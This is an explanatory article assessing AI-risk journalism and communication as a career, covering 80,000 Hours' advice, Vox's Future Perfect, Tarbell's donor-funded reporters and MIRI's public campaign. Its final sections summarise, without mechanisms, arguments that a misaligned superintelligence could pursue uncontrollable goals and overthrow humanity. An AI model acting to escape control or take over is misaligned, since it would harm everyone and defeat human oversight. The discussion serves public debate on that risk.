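# Is journalism, media or content creation about AI risk a high-impact career path?

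## What 80,000 Hours advises, and whether communication is neglected

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. The term as used here doesn't cover nearer harms, such as biased decisions or lost jobs. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and other prominent people signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has regarded AI risk as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. The organisation, named after the rough number of hours in a working life, grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how money or a career can do the most good.

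People who want to reduce AI risk have mostly gone into technical research or policy. A smaller number report, write books, make videos, host podcasts or run campaigns for people outside the field, which is usually called AI safety communication. Whether this is a high-impact career depends on several steps. Someone has to produce work that would not otherwise exist, and an audience has to pay attention to it. Some of that audience then has to change its beliefs about AI, or come to care more about AI relative to other issues, which political scientists call a rise in salience. Finally, voters, officials or company employees have to make a different decision as a result. Any harm the work does, such as spreading an error or provoking opposition, reduces its net benefit.

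The steps are more like numbers multiplied together than numbers added up. An excellent article achieves nothing if nobody reads it, and neither does a widely read one that a rival would have published the next morning. The second article lacks counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if a person does the work and what would have happened anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened anyway, so career advisers use neglectedness as a proxy, meaning how little money and effort a problem or method receives relative to its importance. The proxy is imperfect, since a method can attract few people because others have overlooked it or because it does not work very well.

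### The journalism review

In its career review *Journalism*, 80,000 Hours rates the path "Sometimes recommended — personal fit dependent", meaning it will be the highest-impact option for some people if they are unusually well suited to it. 80,000 Hours first published the review in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, and updated it in April 2023. The review covers journalism in general and includes AI among the subjects that deserve more coverage, along with nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and the decline of liberal democracy.

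Reporters can have an impact by helping good policies pass and bad ones fail, exposing misconduct, prompting readers to donate or change careers, and putting new topics up for debate. 80,000 Hours is particularly keen on people becoming credible science and technology reporters. This requires no technical training, and people with technical skills relevant to a major problem can probably do more good outside journalism.

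There is little evidence that any of this works. 80,000 Hours says it struggled to find systematic studies of journalism's impact, and the one it cites is a Gates Foundation-funded white paper on the investigative outlet ProPublica. It relies instead on individual cases and acknowledges their weaknesses. In March 2020 the writer Zeynep Tufekci argued in *The New York Times* for wearing masks against COVID-19, contradicting public health experts. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its advice in April, and a scientist there who had been pushing for the change called Tufekci's criticism the "tipping point". But the agency may have been heading that way already, in which case the article brought the change forward by days or weeks. In another case, press reports about the conduct of Scott Pruitt, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, led to Pruitt's resignation,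 but the effect was limited because an ideologically similar successor took over.

These cases are also all famous successes, so they suggest that journalism can matter a great deal but don't show how often it does. 80,000 Hours thinks much of journalism probably has minimal impact. Outlets duplicate one another's stories and race to publish first even when readers gain nothing from the speed. Because they depend on advertising or subscriptions, they reward whatever holds attention, which favours drama and controversy. Junior reporters often have their stories assigned by an editor and have no control over the headline, which far more people read than the article. Columnists have the most freedom, but their jobs are among the hardest to get.

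Some journalism does damage. The review's main example is the 2002 *New York Times* report on Iraq's supposed pursuit of parts for nuclear weapons, which officials cited in making the case for war. Careful work can also backfire. Advocates who argued publicly for open borders may have given their opponents a term of abuse. Some people worry that stories about impressive AI capabilities could encourage an arms race.

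The audience for a single article is often modest. Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Future Perfect, a donor-funded section of the news site Vox, told 80,000 Hours in 2019 that a typical story drew 15,000 to 20,000 readers and a very successful one 100,000. Some drew only 2,000, but Piper thought that could be enough if the right person read the story.

Ordinary journalism pays poorly given how competitive it is. US government statisticians counted about 47,100 journalists in 2021, with median pay of $48,370. They expected the number of jobs to fall by 9% by 2031, but still projected about 4,900 openings a year. In Britain, the trade magazine *Press Gazette* put the number of journalists at 96,000 in 2020, up from about 78,000 in 2018, and the average advertised salary at £35,244, although 80,000 Hours doubts that the two countries count journalists in the same way. All of these figures predate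 the AI boom. Specialist employers can pay much more. In 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* carried an advertisement from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, for a writer and editor at $150,000 to $180,000. A remote post for a senior communications associate in AI safety, advertised on the same board that year, offered $60,000 to $80,000. Two advertisements are a small sample, but they suggest that the average reporter's pay is a poor guide to pay in this niche.

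### A few communicators with most of the audience

A companion page, 80,000 Hours' *Communicating ideas*, dates from September 2023 and covers public communication of every kind, from blogging to street campaigns. 80,000 Hours argues for this work because ideas spread easily and persist, there is little commercial incentive to spread the ones that matter to society, and the most successful communicators achieve far more than typical ones. Some reach millions, while others struggle to persuade a few friends, so 80,000 Hours calls communication a high-risk strategy in which efforts "might very well come to nothing".

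An invented example shows how much depends on the rare success. Suppose a graduate who starts writing about AI risk will end up in one of three positions. Suppose also that a newspaper hiring a columnist would otherwise have found someone who covered AI nearly as well, but nobody else would have started the graduate's newsletter.

| Outcome (all figures invented) | Chance | Readers a year | Expected readers | Share who would not have got the message otherwise | Expected added readers |
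|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small newsletter | 90% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 100% | 4,500 |
| Established reporter | 9% | 100,000 | 9,000 | 50% | 4,500 |
| Star columnist | 1% | 5,000,000 | 50,000 | 20% | 10,000 |
| Total | 100% | | 63,500 | | 19,000 |

Almost four-fifths of the expected readers come from the one-in-a-hundred outcome, although the graduate has a nine-in-ten chance of ending up with 5,000. Replaceability then reduces the total by about 70%, and the reduction is greatest for the most glamorous job because it has the strongest other candidates. The result is also very sensitive to the chance of stardom, which nobody knows. If that chance is one in a thousand, and the difference is added to the chance of the newsletter outcome, the expected added readership falls from 19,000 to about 10,000. Greater reach also amplifies a mistaken message as much as a good one.

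Early signs of talent matter a great deal in a field like this. 80,000 Hours gives some markers of promise after two to four years, which it describes as extremely rough:

- YouTube videos that often reach 100,000 views, or TikTok videos that often get 100,000 likes
- a podcast with over 1,000 subscribers and about 3,000 downloads for a typical episode
- a newsletter with over 5,000 subscribers
- 10,000 followers on Twitter
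- for would-be journalists, work in more than two major publications

By comparison, fewer than 1% of YouTube channels have over 100,000 subscribers. The markers all measure reach, which is only one step of the chain. This is partly deliberate, because 80,000 Hours advises beginners to first build an audience and credibility, on any subject, and turn to the most important ideas later. It adds that a small but influential audience can be worth more than a large one.

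### The advice in 2026

The 2026 site menu of 80,000 Hours has a group of "AI-focused career paths", which includes technical research, governance and information security. It lists journalism separately, under "Other top paths", with nuclear security and US electoral politics. A menu is weak evidence, particularly when the review behind the entry is several years old, but 80,000 Hours evidently has not placed journalism among the top ways to reduce AI risk.

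80,000 Hours' more recent statements are more favourable. *AI safety advocacy*, a review written after California's AI transparency law of September 2025, gives advocacy the same "Sometimes recommended" rating, this time after an in-depth investigation. It calls such careers "impactful and often neglected", and counts shaping public perceptions as advocacy, along with lobbying and organising. One expert told 80,000 Hours that the field urgently needs people who know how to win media coverage and attention online. 80,000 Hours also warns in the review that the job market is small and that success is hard to attribute, especially in work on public opinion, where many others are already talking about AI.

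Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, went further in a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. After describing a shortage of people to run organisations, Todd called communications "another huge bottleneck" and included "being an individual writer" in that category. Todd reasoned that everyone is talking about AI but very few people have taken in what is happening. On this view, communication work could be neglected even though there is so much AI news.

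Todd also told Qureshi that people can move into communications and policy roles within a couple of months. That is plausible for an experienced press officer joining an existing organisation, but much less plausible for someone who has to build an audience, because 80,000 Hours looks for the first signs of promise only after two to four years. In the same interview, Todd cited a forecast by Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who sees a 60% chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028. Anyone who believes that forecast has a strong reason to favour people who already have the skills or the audience over beginners.

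### Is communication neglected?

Much of this debate takes place on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and on LessWrong, a neighbouring site with many posts about AI safety. The most direct case for reporters is *The case for journalism on AI*, an early 2025 forum post by a new employee of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which trains journalists and places them in newsrooms. It includes an estimate by Shakeel Hashim, also of Tarbell, that only about 20 journalists in the world covered AI full-time and roughly another 100 part-time. Outlets that depend on clicks have little reason to pay for slow, technical reporting, and people in AI safety who might have done it well went into research or policy. The post also claims that grantmakers value an additional AI journalist more than an additional researcher in policy or alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the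 goals their designers intend).

If the estimate was roughly right, a few dozen good recruits would have changed the field. But it came from an organisation that exists to train such recruits, and the claim about grantmakers doesn't name any of them. According to the same post, AI was also one of the few subjects on which newsrooms were trying to expand, which is evidence against neglect. A publisher that has already decided to hire an AI reporter will hire somebody, so a reporter concerned about AI risk adds only the difference between their coverage and the runner-up's. That difference may be large on such a technical subject, but it is much smaller than the value of the whole job.

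Funding is harder to compare, because the available estimates do not separate journalism and video from other advocacy. The closest estimate is in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, a report by Michael Dickens that the research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned. Its summary, which Rethink Priorities drafted, puts the funding for turning safety ideas into action, including advocacy and communication, at less than 10% of the funding for research. That is a quick estimate, and Dickens writes in the body of the report that he did not seriously try to measure the split. He also cites a count by Jason Green-Lowe of about three AI governance researchers for every advocate. Both comparisons count communicators together with lobbyists, so a shortage of people to draft bills and brief officials could explain much of the gap.

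BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, had given over $200,000 to independent AI safety creators in six months and wanted to triple that by the end of the year, according to its 2026 post *AI safety comms work that I would be excited to see*. The $200,000 is not much more than Epoch AI was offering a single editor. BlueDot sees "no clear way to make a living" from such content, which supports the claim that the market will not supply it and is also a warning to anyone thinking of quitting a job to make it.

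People in the field mostly say they want more of this work. When Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 attendees of a 2024 meeting of EA leaders, media skills were among the most wanted, along with leadership and policy expertise. 80,000 Hours cites another survey, in which AI safety leaders picked advocacy as the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance. BlueDot's *AI safety needs more public-facing advocacy* bases its conclusion on about 30 conversations, mainly in Britain. These are small groups of people who know one another's views. Their answers are decent evidence of what organisations in the field would like to hire for, but much weaker evidence that more communication would reduce AI risk.

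Some sceptics think the neglect is exaggerated. In April 2025 Severin Seehrich and Benjamin Schmidt asked why LessWrong barely addressed governance and outreach (*Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*). Someone replied that these subjects made up something like 15% of submissions and were probably tied for the most popular category on the site. But LessWrong posts mostly reach people who already know about AI risk, so this does not show that anyone is reaching the public.

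Others doubt that a lack of public attention holds AI safety back. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a 2026 proposal on the EA Forum, calls for a body that would turn audience research into free guidance on how to talk about AI, as the British organisation Climate Outreach does for climate change. One commenter replied that public engagement was not a bottleneck and that competing narratives already overwhelmed people. Martin Underwood asked which audience the proposal was for and suggested that policy audiences and professional groups might come first. The proposal's author agreed that engagement was not a direct bottleneck, but argued that governments respond to how prominent an issue is and that they are running out of time to act.

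Much of the disagreement comes down to Underwood's question, because the two camps often have different audiences in mind. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, another 2026 post, includes a guess that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk. If so, awareness is scarce among the people for whom it matters most. But an adviser or a lobbyist is better placed to hold that conversation than a YouTuber. Journalists may help indirectly. 80,000 Hours has heard anecdotally of several policy advocates who found accessible articles in mainstream outlets very useful for explaining an issue to policymakers.

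Communicating about AI risk can also do harm if the message comes across wrong. The fullest treatment of this danger is still an early one, Holden Karnofsky's *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023). Karnofsky thought that very few people understood many of the key ideas about AI and that a little more awareness could snowball. But he warned that when communicators say AI could soon be immensely powerful and that building it in haste is dangerous, listeners may absorb only the first point, which is easier to grasp, and resolve to help the right country or company build it first. He wrote that he had seen this happen in several significant instances, which he did not identify, and he worried most about national security officials. Dickens agrees that talk of AI's importance has encouraged people to build it, but thinks advocates can avoid this by stressing the risk.

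Karnofsky recommended aiming for real understanding through sustained, repeated contact, and being wary of viral simplification. This approach suits a newsletter writer or a beat reporter better than a maker of short clips, and it gives up some of the very large audiences on which the expected-value argument depends. One reply on the Forum called the post too self-assured and complained that it relied on many other posts.

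The difficulty of the message also affects who should try to convey it. BlueDot would rather help people who are already excellent at writing, filming or editing learn about AI safety than teach safety specialists to make content. It also reports that safety organisations hesitate to hire creators who lack a background in safety. *AI safety is maturing*, a Forum post about the field's job market, observes that motivated junior applicants may be plentiful, and that the field is short of senior professionals with years of judgement in areas such as communications, policy and management.

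## Donor-funded reporting: Vox's Future Perfect and the Tarbell Fellowship

Some donors pay for the slow, technical reporting on AI that the market does little to support. They can fund a news outlet's desk on a chosen subject, which is how Vox's Future Perfect began, or pay the salaries of reporters placed at other news outlets, as the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism does. The value of either approach depends on how much reporting the money adds.

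### A desk inside Vox

Vox launched Future Perfect in October 2018 with a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. Piper said in *Future Perfect*, a 2019 talk about the section's first year, that its founders, Dylan Matthews and Ezra Klein, had long argued about how little of the daily news was important. Klein used to reply that if they covered what really mattered, they would write only about malaria. The new section was meant to step back from the news cycle and cover global health, animal welfare and threats to human survival, including AI. Piper, Matthews and Klein were all effective altruists, but Vox kept the movement's name off the section so that neither would be held responsible for the other.

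The grant paid for a few writers, an editor and a social media manager, and let Matthews leave the politics beat. Other departments at Vox had page-view targets, but Future Perfect did not need a certain number of views to survive. Four years later, Future Perfect (2023) said in a newsletter that it relied on grants for much the same reason, because subjects the media usually ignore don't tend to draw big audiences.

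About 10,000 people read almost everything Future Perfect published. One article, on the backlash against plant-based meat, reached 2.5 million people in a few days, more than a hundred times the typical readership Piper reported to 80,000 Hours. Stories about AI did "pretty well", while those on global development rarely reached people beyond the regular readers. Piper said that without the grants, Vox planned to keep the writers but would probably have moved them towards AI and plant-based meat. So in 2019, at least, the grants mainly preserved coverage of global poverty, and Vox would have gone on covering AI without them.

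Matthews, by contrast, thought the section's more unusual pieces probably wouldn't have existed otherwise, as he wrote in a Vox newsletter looking back on the first year. He counted the section's AI coverage among its achievements because he thought it put ethics first rather than treating it as an afterthought. Both accounts could be right, since a newsroom chasing page views might publish as many AI stories but worse ones.

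Piper's one hard number for the section's impact was that in 2018, donors who named Vox as their reason gave roughly $250,000 to charities through the charity evaluator GiveWell. Many donors give no reason, so the true figure was probably higher, but Future Perfect existed for only the last few months of that year. There is no comparable count for AI, and Piper was unsure that publicity about AI did any good. Readers might conclude that tech companies are careless and need regulating, and miss the harder message that anyone who builds advanced AI could run into unsolved technical problems, even under strict rules.

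Grant funding is also unstable. Rockefeller did not renew its grant after the first year, although it was not especially unhappy with the work. In August 2022, the family foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave Future Perfect a grant for a reporting project planned for 2023. FTX collapsed that November. Vox paused the project and disclosed the grant to readers in *The 15 most read Future Perfect stories of 2022* (2022). The grant was $200,000, and Vox promised to give what remained to a restitution fund if one was set up, according to Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant*. ProPublica (2022), which had received $1.6 million from the same foundation, announced that it would return the money and ended the relationship.

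### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Piper reported on OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the company changed its policy only a few days later. Two leaders of the team working on how to control AI more capable than humans had just resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, at first announced it with only the words "I resigned."

On Friday 17 May, Piper (2024) explained former employees' silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. OpenAI's exit agreement forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned and that was likely worth millions of dollars.

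After publication, OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Piper's sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." On Saturday Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that the exit documents had included a provision for cancelling equity. He apologised, claimed not to have known about the provision and said the company was changing the documents.

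Piper published some of those documents the following Wednesday in a second story for Vox. Altman's signature was on the April 2023 incorporation papers that gave the company broad power over former employees' equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that contained the threat in plain language. In two cases OpenAI gave people seven days to sign. When one former employee refused and consulted a lawyer, the company changed tactics and warned that he could be excluded from future chances to sell his shares.

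The same day, executives answered questions about the contract at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). OpenAI also told Vox that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from theirs, unless the promise not to criticise was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company wrote to former staff on Thursday to confirm that it was releasing most of them.

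OpenAI might have fixed part of this anyway. Kwon told employees that the team had noticed the equity provision about a month before. But OpenAI representatives were still warning departing employees that spring that refusing to sign could affect their equity, and the company did not mention any correction under way in its first reply to Piper. Kwon's remark was also only about the equity provision, so it is not evidence that OpenAI had been planning to let former employees speak freely.

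Another reporter might have got the story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, had confirmed publicly that he gave up his equity to leave without signing, so anyone following the company closely had a lead. But the documents came from people who chose to trust Piper, who had been interviewing OpenAI's founders since 2019. Most plausibly, the story ended the equity threat some weeks or months early and made a bigger difference to the people who had already signed. The donors' share of the credit is less certain than Piper's, because Vox might well have kept an AI reporter without their funding.

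Former employees have since criticised OpenAI in public. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on a brief that twelve of them filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and quoted the former researcher Todor Markov, who called Altman "a person of low integrity". A statement like that would have cost anyone bound by the old agreement a lot of money. Whether such criticism makes a catastrophe less likely depends on what regulators, courts or the company do with the information. The change also does little for people who still work at OpenAI. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three employees dismissed in autumn 2026 alleged the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information.

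### The Tarbell Fellowship

Tarbell, which began in 2022, tries to increase the number of reporters who can do this kind of work. Its year-long fellowship starts with a three-month, full-time remote course in AI and journalism, which ends with a week in person. Fellows then work as reporters in a newsroom from September to May, with a possible second year. Hosts have included *TIME*, Bloomberg, NBC News, *The Guardian* and *MIT Technology Review*.

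For 2027–28, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's *Fellowship* lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, depending on experience and city. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years' professional experience, get $115,000 to $135,000. The lowest salary, $75,000, is over 50% more than the median American journalist earned in 2021. Tarbell rarely sponsors visas, so most fellows must already have the right to work where their newsroom is, in the United States, Britain or Hong Kong.

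The Tarbell Fellowship has few places, though its cohort grew from seven fellows in 2024 to sixteen in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Sixteen is still a lot for a beat that Hashim estimates has only about 20 full-time reporters. How much the fellowship matters depends on how many fellows stay on the beat.

Tarbell gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants, lists 17 grants worth $25,993,457 between 2022 and 2026. Coefficient Giving gave 89% of that, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave 8%, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI, gave $150,000, or about 1%. If Coefficient Giving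 lost interest, as Rockefeller did in Future Perfect, Tarbell would find it very hard to replace the money.

At the 2027–28 rates, sixteen ordinary fellows would cost between $1.2 million and $1.9 million in salaries, so Tarbell has also been able to offer grants to individual reporters and, in October 2026, to launch a fund for whole newsrooms. The fund, first reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026), is due to distribute at least $10 million by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the fund's priorities, which include investigations of AI companies and their lobbying, AI policy, incidents, China and jobs, as well as AI's "transformative potential".

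Both of the first grants involve NPR, the American public broadcaster. Its Power and Influence team received $250,000. *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly video show that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make in partnership with NPR, received $480,000, more than twice what BlueDot had given to all its independent creators in six months. Roose and Newton used to host the technology podcast *Hard Fork*, so the show is much more likely to find an audience than a beginner's channel. But well-known hosts can find other backers more easily, so the grant may have made less difference than its size suggests.

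It is harder to establish whether Tarbell's fellows do better work than other reporters. The most specific testimony is from Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several fellows have contacted for articles. In a September 2025 review for Manifund, he wrote that the fellows had read the relevant paper, asked critical questions and typically made far fewer factual errors than the journalists he usually dealt with. He added that by better articles he did not mean ones that agreed with him. Hobbhahn is well placed to spot mistakes in coverage of his own field, but he was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell at the time and could judge only the fellows who contacted him.

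Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was less convinced. He credited Tarbell with sponsoring at least one person who went on to do good work, but was not sure that journalism needed more investment or that people needed fellowships to get into it. He said there was more tech reporting every day and that he never had trouble finding material. Even so, he would have been "fine with giving a bunch more funding". Marcus Abramovitch, another donor, liked Tarbell overall but worried that it wanted to grow too quickly and had not been very cost-effective, though he admitted he had not done many calculations.

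None of these reviewers compared the fellows with similar people who did not get a place. The obvious comparison is with applicants Tarbell narrowly rejected. If most of them became AI reporters anyway, the fellowship mainly saved its fellows a year or two, but it did much more if most of them left journalism or never entered it.

### Who pays the reporter

Tarbell's main protection against donor influence is an editorial firewall, a rule that funders have no say in what is covered or how. The firewall came under attack in autumn 2025, after NBC News published a Tarbell fellow's story about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits critical of the company. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, for the news site Semafor, that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC. OpenAI objected to the funding, not the reporting. Tarbell had paid the author, and the Future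 of Life Institute, which appeared in the story, had helped to fund Tarbell. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". He said it was telling that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media, who would not discuss them on the record, told Tani that fellows work under the newsroom's own editors. Accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI quickly with few restrictions, believe that newsrooms are accepting free labour and tilting their coverage in return.

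Tani acknowledged that fellows had produced real scoops. Some of their stories were positive about AI, and others were critical of both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which has ties to Coefficient Giving. But he warned that, with trust in the media at a record low, editors should think twice about taking in journalists paid by an outside organisation with an ideological point of view. Semafor itself had hosted a fellow earlier that year, but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

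Other critics see Tarbell as a small part of an organised influence campaign. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. Sacks drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture and has traced more than $1 billion to a handful of donors. At the end of 2023, Weiss-Blatt put the total at half a billion dollars in Techdirt's *2023*.

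These totals cover efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI in general, and the hundreds of organisations on Weiss-Blatt's map include university labs as well as think tanks and blogs, so the totals are a poor guide to spending on public persuasion. Tarbell's entire recorded funding is less than 3% of $1 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes an estimate of $5.9 billion from the Bull Moose Project, another critic, for a network centred on Coefficient Giving. The gap between these estimates suggests that they depend heavily on what the critics count.

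Sacks's evidence that the money worked was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the poll is almost no evidence of donors' influence. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, also told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about.

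The charge of an influence campaign includes several accusations, one of which is that funders dictate stories. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile newsletter article, alleges that Tarbell's money buys coverage of AI as "a slow-motion apocalypse". Neither Tani nor the *Washington Examiner*, a conservative outlet, reports a case in which Tarbell or a donor ordered, altered or stopped a story. The *Examiner* reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. But it did not compare the articles with other AI reporters' work, and many of the subjects it lists, such as deepfakes, cheating and the energy use of data centres, have little to do with human extinction. It also points out that negative headlines attract more readers, which would push any reporter towards negative coverage. Tarbell's $10 million fund comes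 closer to steering coverage because it has priority topics, although the newsrooms keep control of their reporting.

Critics have a much stronger case when they accuse funders of selecting who reports. Tarbell gives applicants a work test and an interview before any newsroom meets them. It says it looks for journalistic excellence and an understanding of AI, not ideological alignment. But it also recruits on the EA Forum, where a notice for the fellowship describes the ideal applicants as "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence". The same notice says journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals", which sounds more like an advocate's goal than an editor's. Newsrooms interview the candidates too, but a reporter whose salary someone else pays is hard to turn down when money is short. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced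 major layoffs.

This selection is also a large part of what the donors are paying for, since a fellow who covered AI the same way as the newsroom's own hire would only add one more reporter. A firewall cannot address the selection, because it applies only once the fellow has the job.

The remaining accusation is that readers are not told who funds the reporting. The NBC case supports this, though it is only one case. The disclosure appeared only after the subject of the story had complained. The Future of Life Institute provided a tiny share of Tarbell's funding, but readers of a story that mentions the institute could reasonably want to know about it. Piper said in 2019 that Future Perfect would probably refuse money directly from Open Philanthropy because readers, "and possibly us", might not feel that its writers were free to say what they thought. Tarbell gets most of its money from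 the same foundation, which has since been renamed, and acts as an intermediary between the foundation and the newsroom. This arrangement makes interference less likely but also makes the connection harder for readers to see.

Both sides of the AI debate have kept funding secret. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a November 2026 investigation from a group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct, concluded that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to promote largely pro-industry articles, mostly without disclosing it. Reporters on donor-funded salaries can at least avoid being criticized for secrecy by insisting that the first version of a story disclose their funding. If they write anything damaging about an AI company, they should expect the company to find out who pays them.

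## Speaking to the public directly: MIRI and online video

A reporter on a donor-funded salary still needs an editor to accept each story. Authors, campaigners and video makers can argue for whatever they believe, but they have to find their own audience, and no newsroom vouches for them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, has chosen to address the public directly, hoping to persuade governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

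### MIRI's change of strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. He soon decided this was wrong, and from about 2003 the organisation concentrated on the alignment problem. In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

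MIRI had become more pessimistic about research. A programme it began in 2017 had largely failed, and it thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time. Meanwhile, the public was taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

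MIRI wants an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. If governments won't go that far, it wants them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to impose a halt later. It thought such efforts "very unlikely to save us" but rated every other plan it knew of even lower.

In a communications strategy published in May, MIRI (2024) named policymakers and their staff as its main audience. It also hoped to reach their advisers, particularly those with national security experience, and it hoped to reach the general public because elected politicians want to please voters. It planned to keep talking to technical experts, partly so that someone would hold its arguments to a high standard.

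MIRI claimed that many people at more diplomatic organisations agreed with it in private but softened their message in public. If so, a blunt communicator adds something the others don't, and has a stronger case for counterfactual impact than most people who write about AI. But outsiders can't easily check what unnamed people say in private. MIRI accepted that it would lose some invitations by being blunt, but it was more afraid that a softer message would lead to laws so full of compromises that they achieved nothing.

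Some people doubted that MIRI was suited to this work. In a note to the January post, one staff member argued that research was still MIRI's greater strength. He thought that technical arguments aimed at government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies were scarcer than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A commenter on the EA Forum predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and discourage people from doing technical research.

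Hiring was difficult too. MIRI wanted people who write extremely well, use only valid arguments and share its outlook, and it seldom found all three in one person. Like BlueDot, it thinks it is easier to explain AI risk to a good writer than to teach someone who understands the risk to write well. One recruit, who had taught high school English for nineteen years, wrote in *Communications in Hard Mode* that they were still struggling to find a voice at MIRI six months after leaving the classroom. In its recap of 2024, MIRI admits that it made many false starts in explaining upsetting, sometimes technical ideas to newcomers, and that these helped delay its new website.

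### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

MIRI's largest attempt so far to reach the public is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published on 16 September 2025. They argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses methods like today's to build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans at every kind of mental work. Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) that this message might turn some people off.

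The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, according to MIRI's December fundraising appeal (2025). A book can make a weekly list without an enormous readership, and this one had only about 5,000 pre-orders at one point before publication. Interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares drew millions of views, so probably far more people encountered the argument in a video or podcast than in print. The book cost MIRI much more to produce and promote than it earned, as the authors had expected.

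Reviewers disagreed sharply. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) pointed out that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but added that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Jakub Kraus, reviewing the book for Lawfare, found its prose persuasive but its central thesis unproven. Kraus thought Yudkowsky and Soares had not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

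Clara Collier, who also worries about superintelligence, made a more detailed criticism in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*. She concentrates on the claim that humanity gets only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence. On this argument, engineers usually learn from their mistakes, so a single attempt will almost certainly fail. But Collier points out that this assumes researchers can learn very little from today's systems about the dangerous ones. That would be plausible if AI jumped from below human ability to far above it in a very short time (a "fast takeoff"), which the book covers in two sentences. If progress is more continuous, researchers can practise on weaker systems first. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, but Collier does not accept this.

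Collier also suspects that the conclusion came before the evidence. According to the book, AI systems will have strange, uncontrollable goals because companies grow the systems through training instead of designing them by hand. But Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would design the systems themselves.

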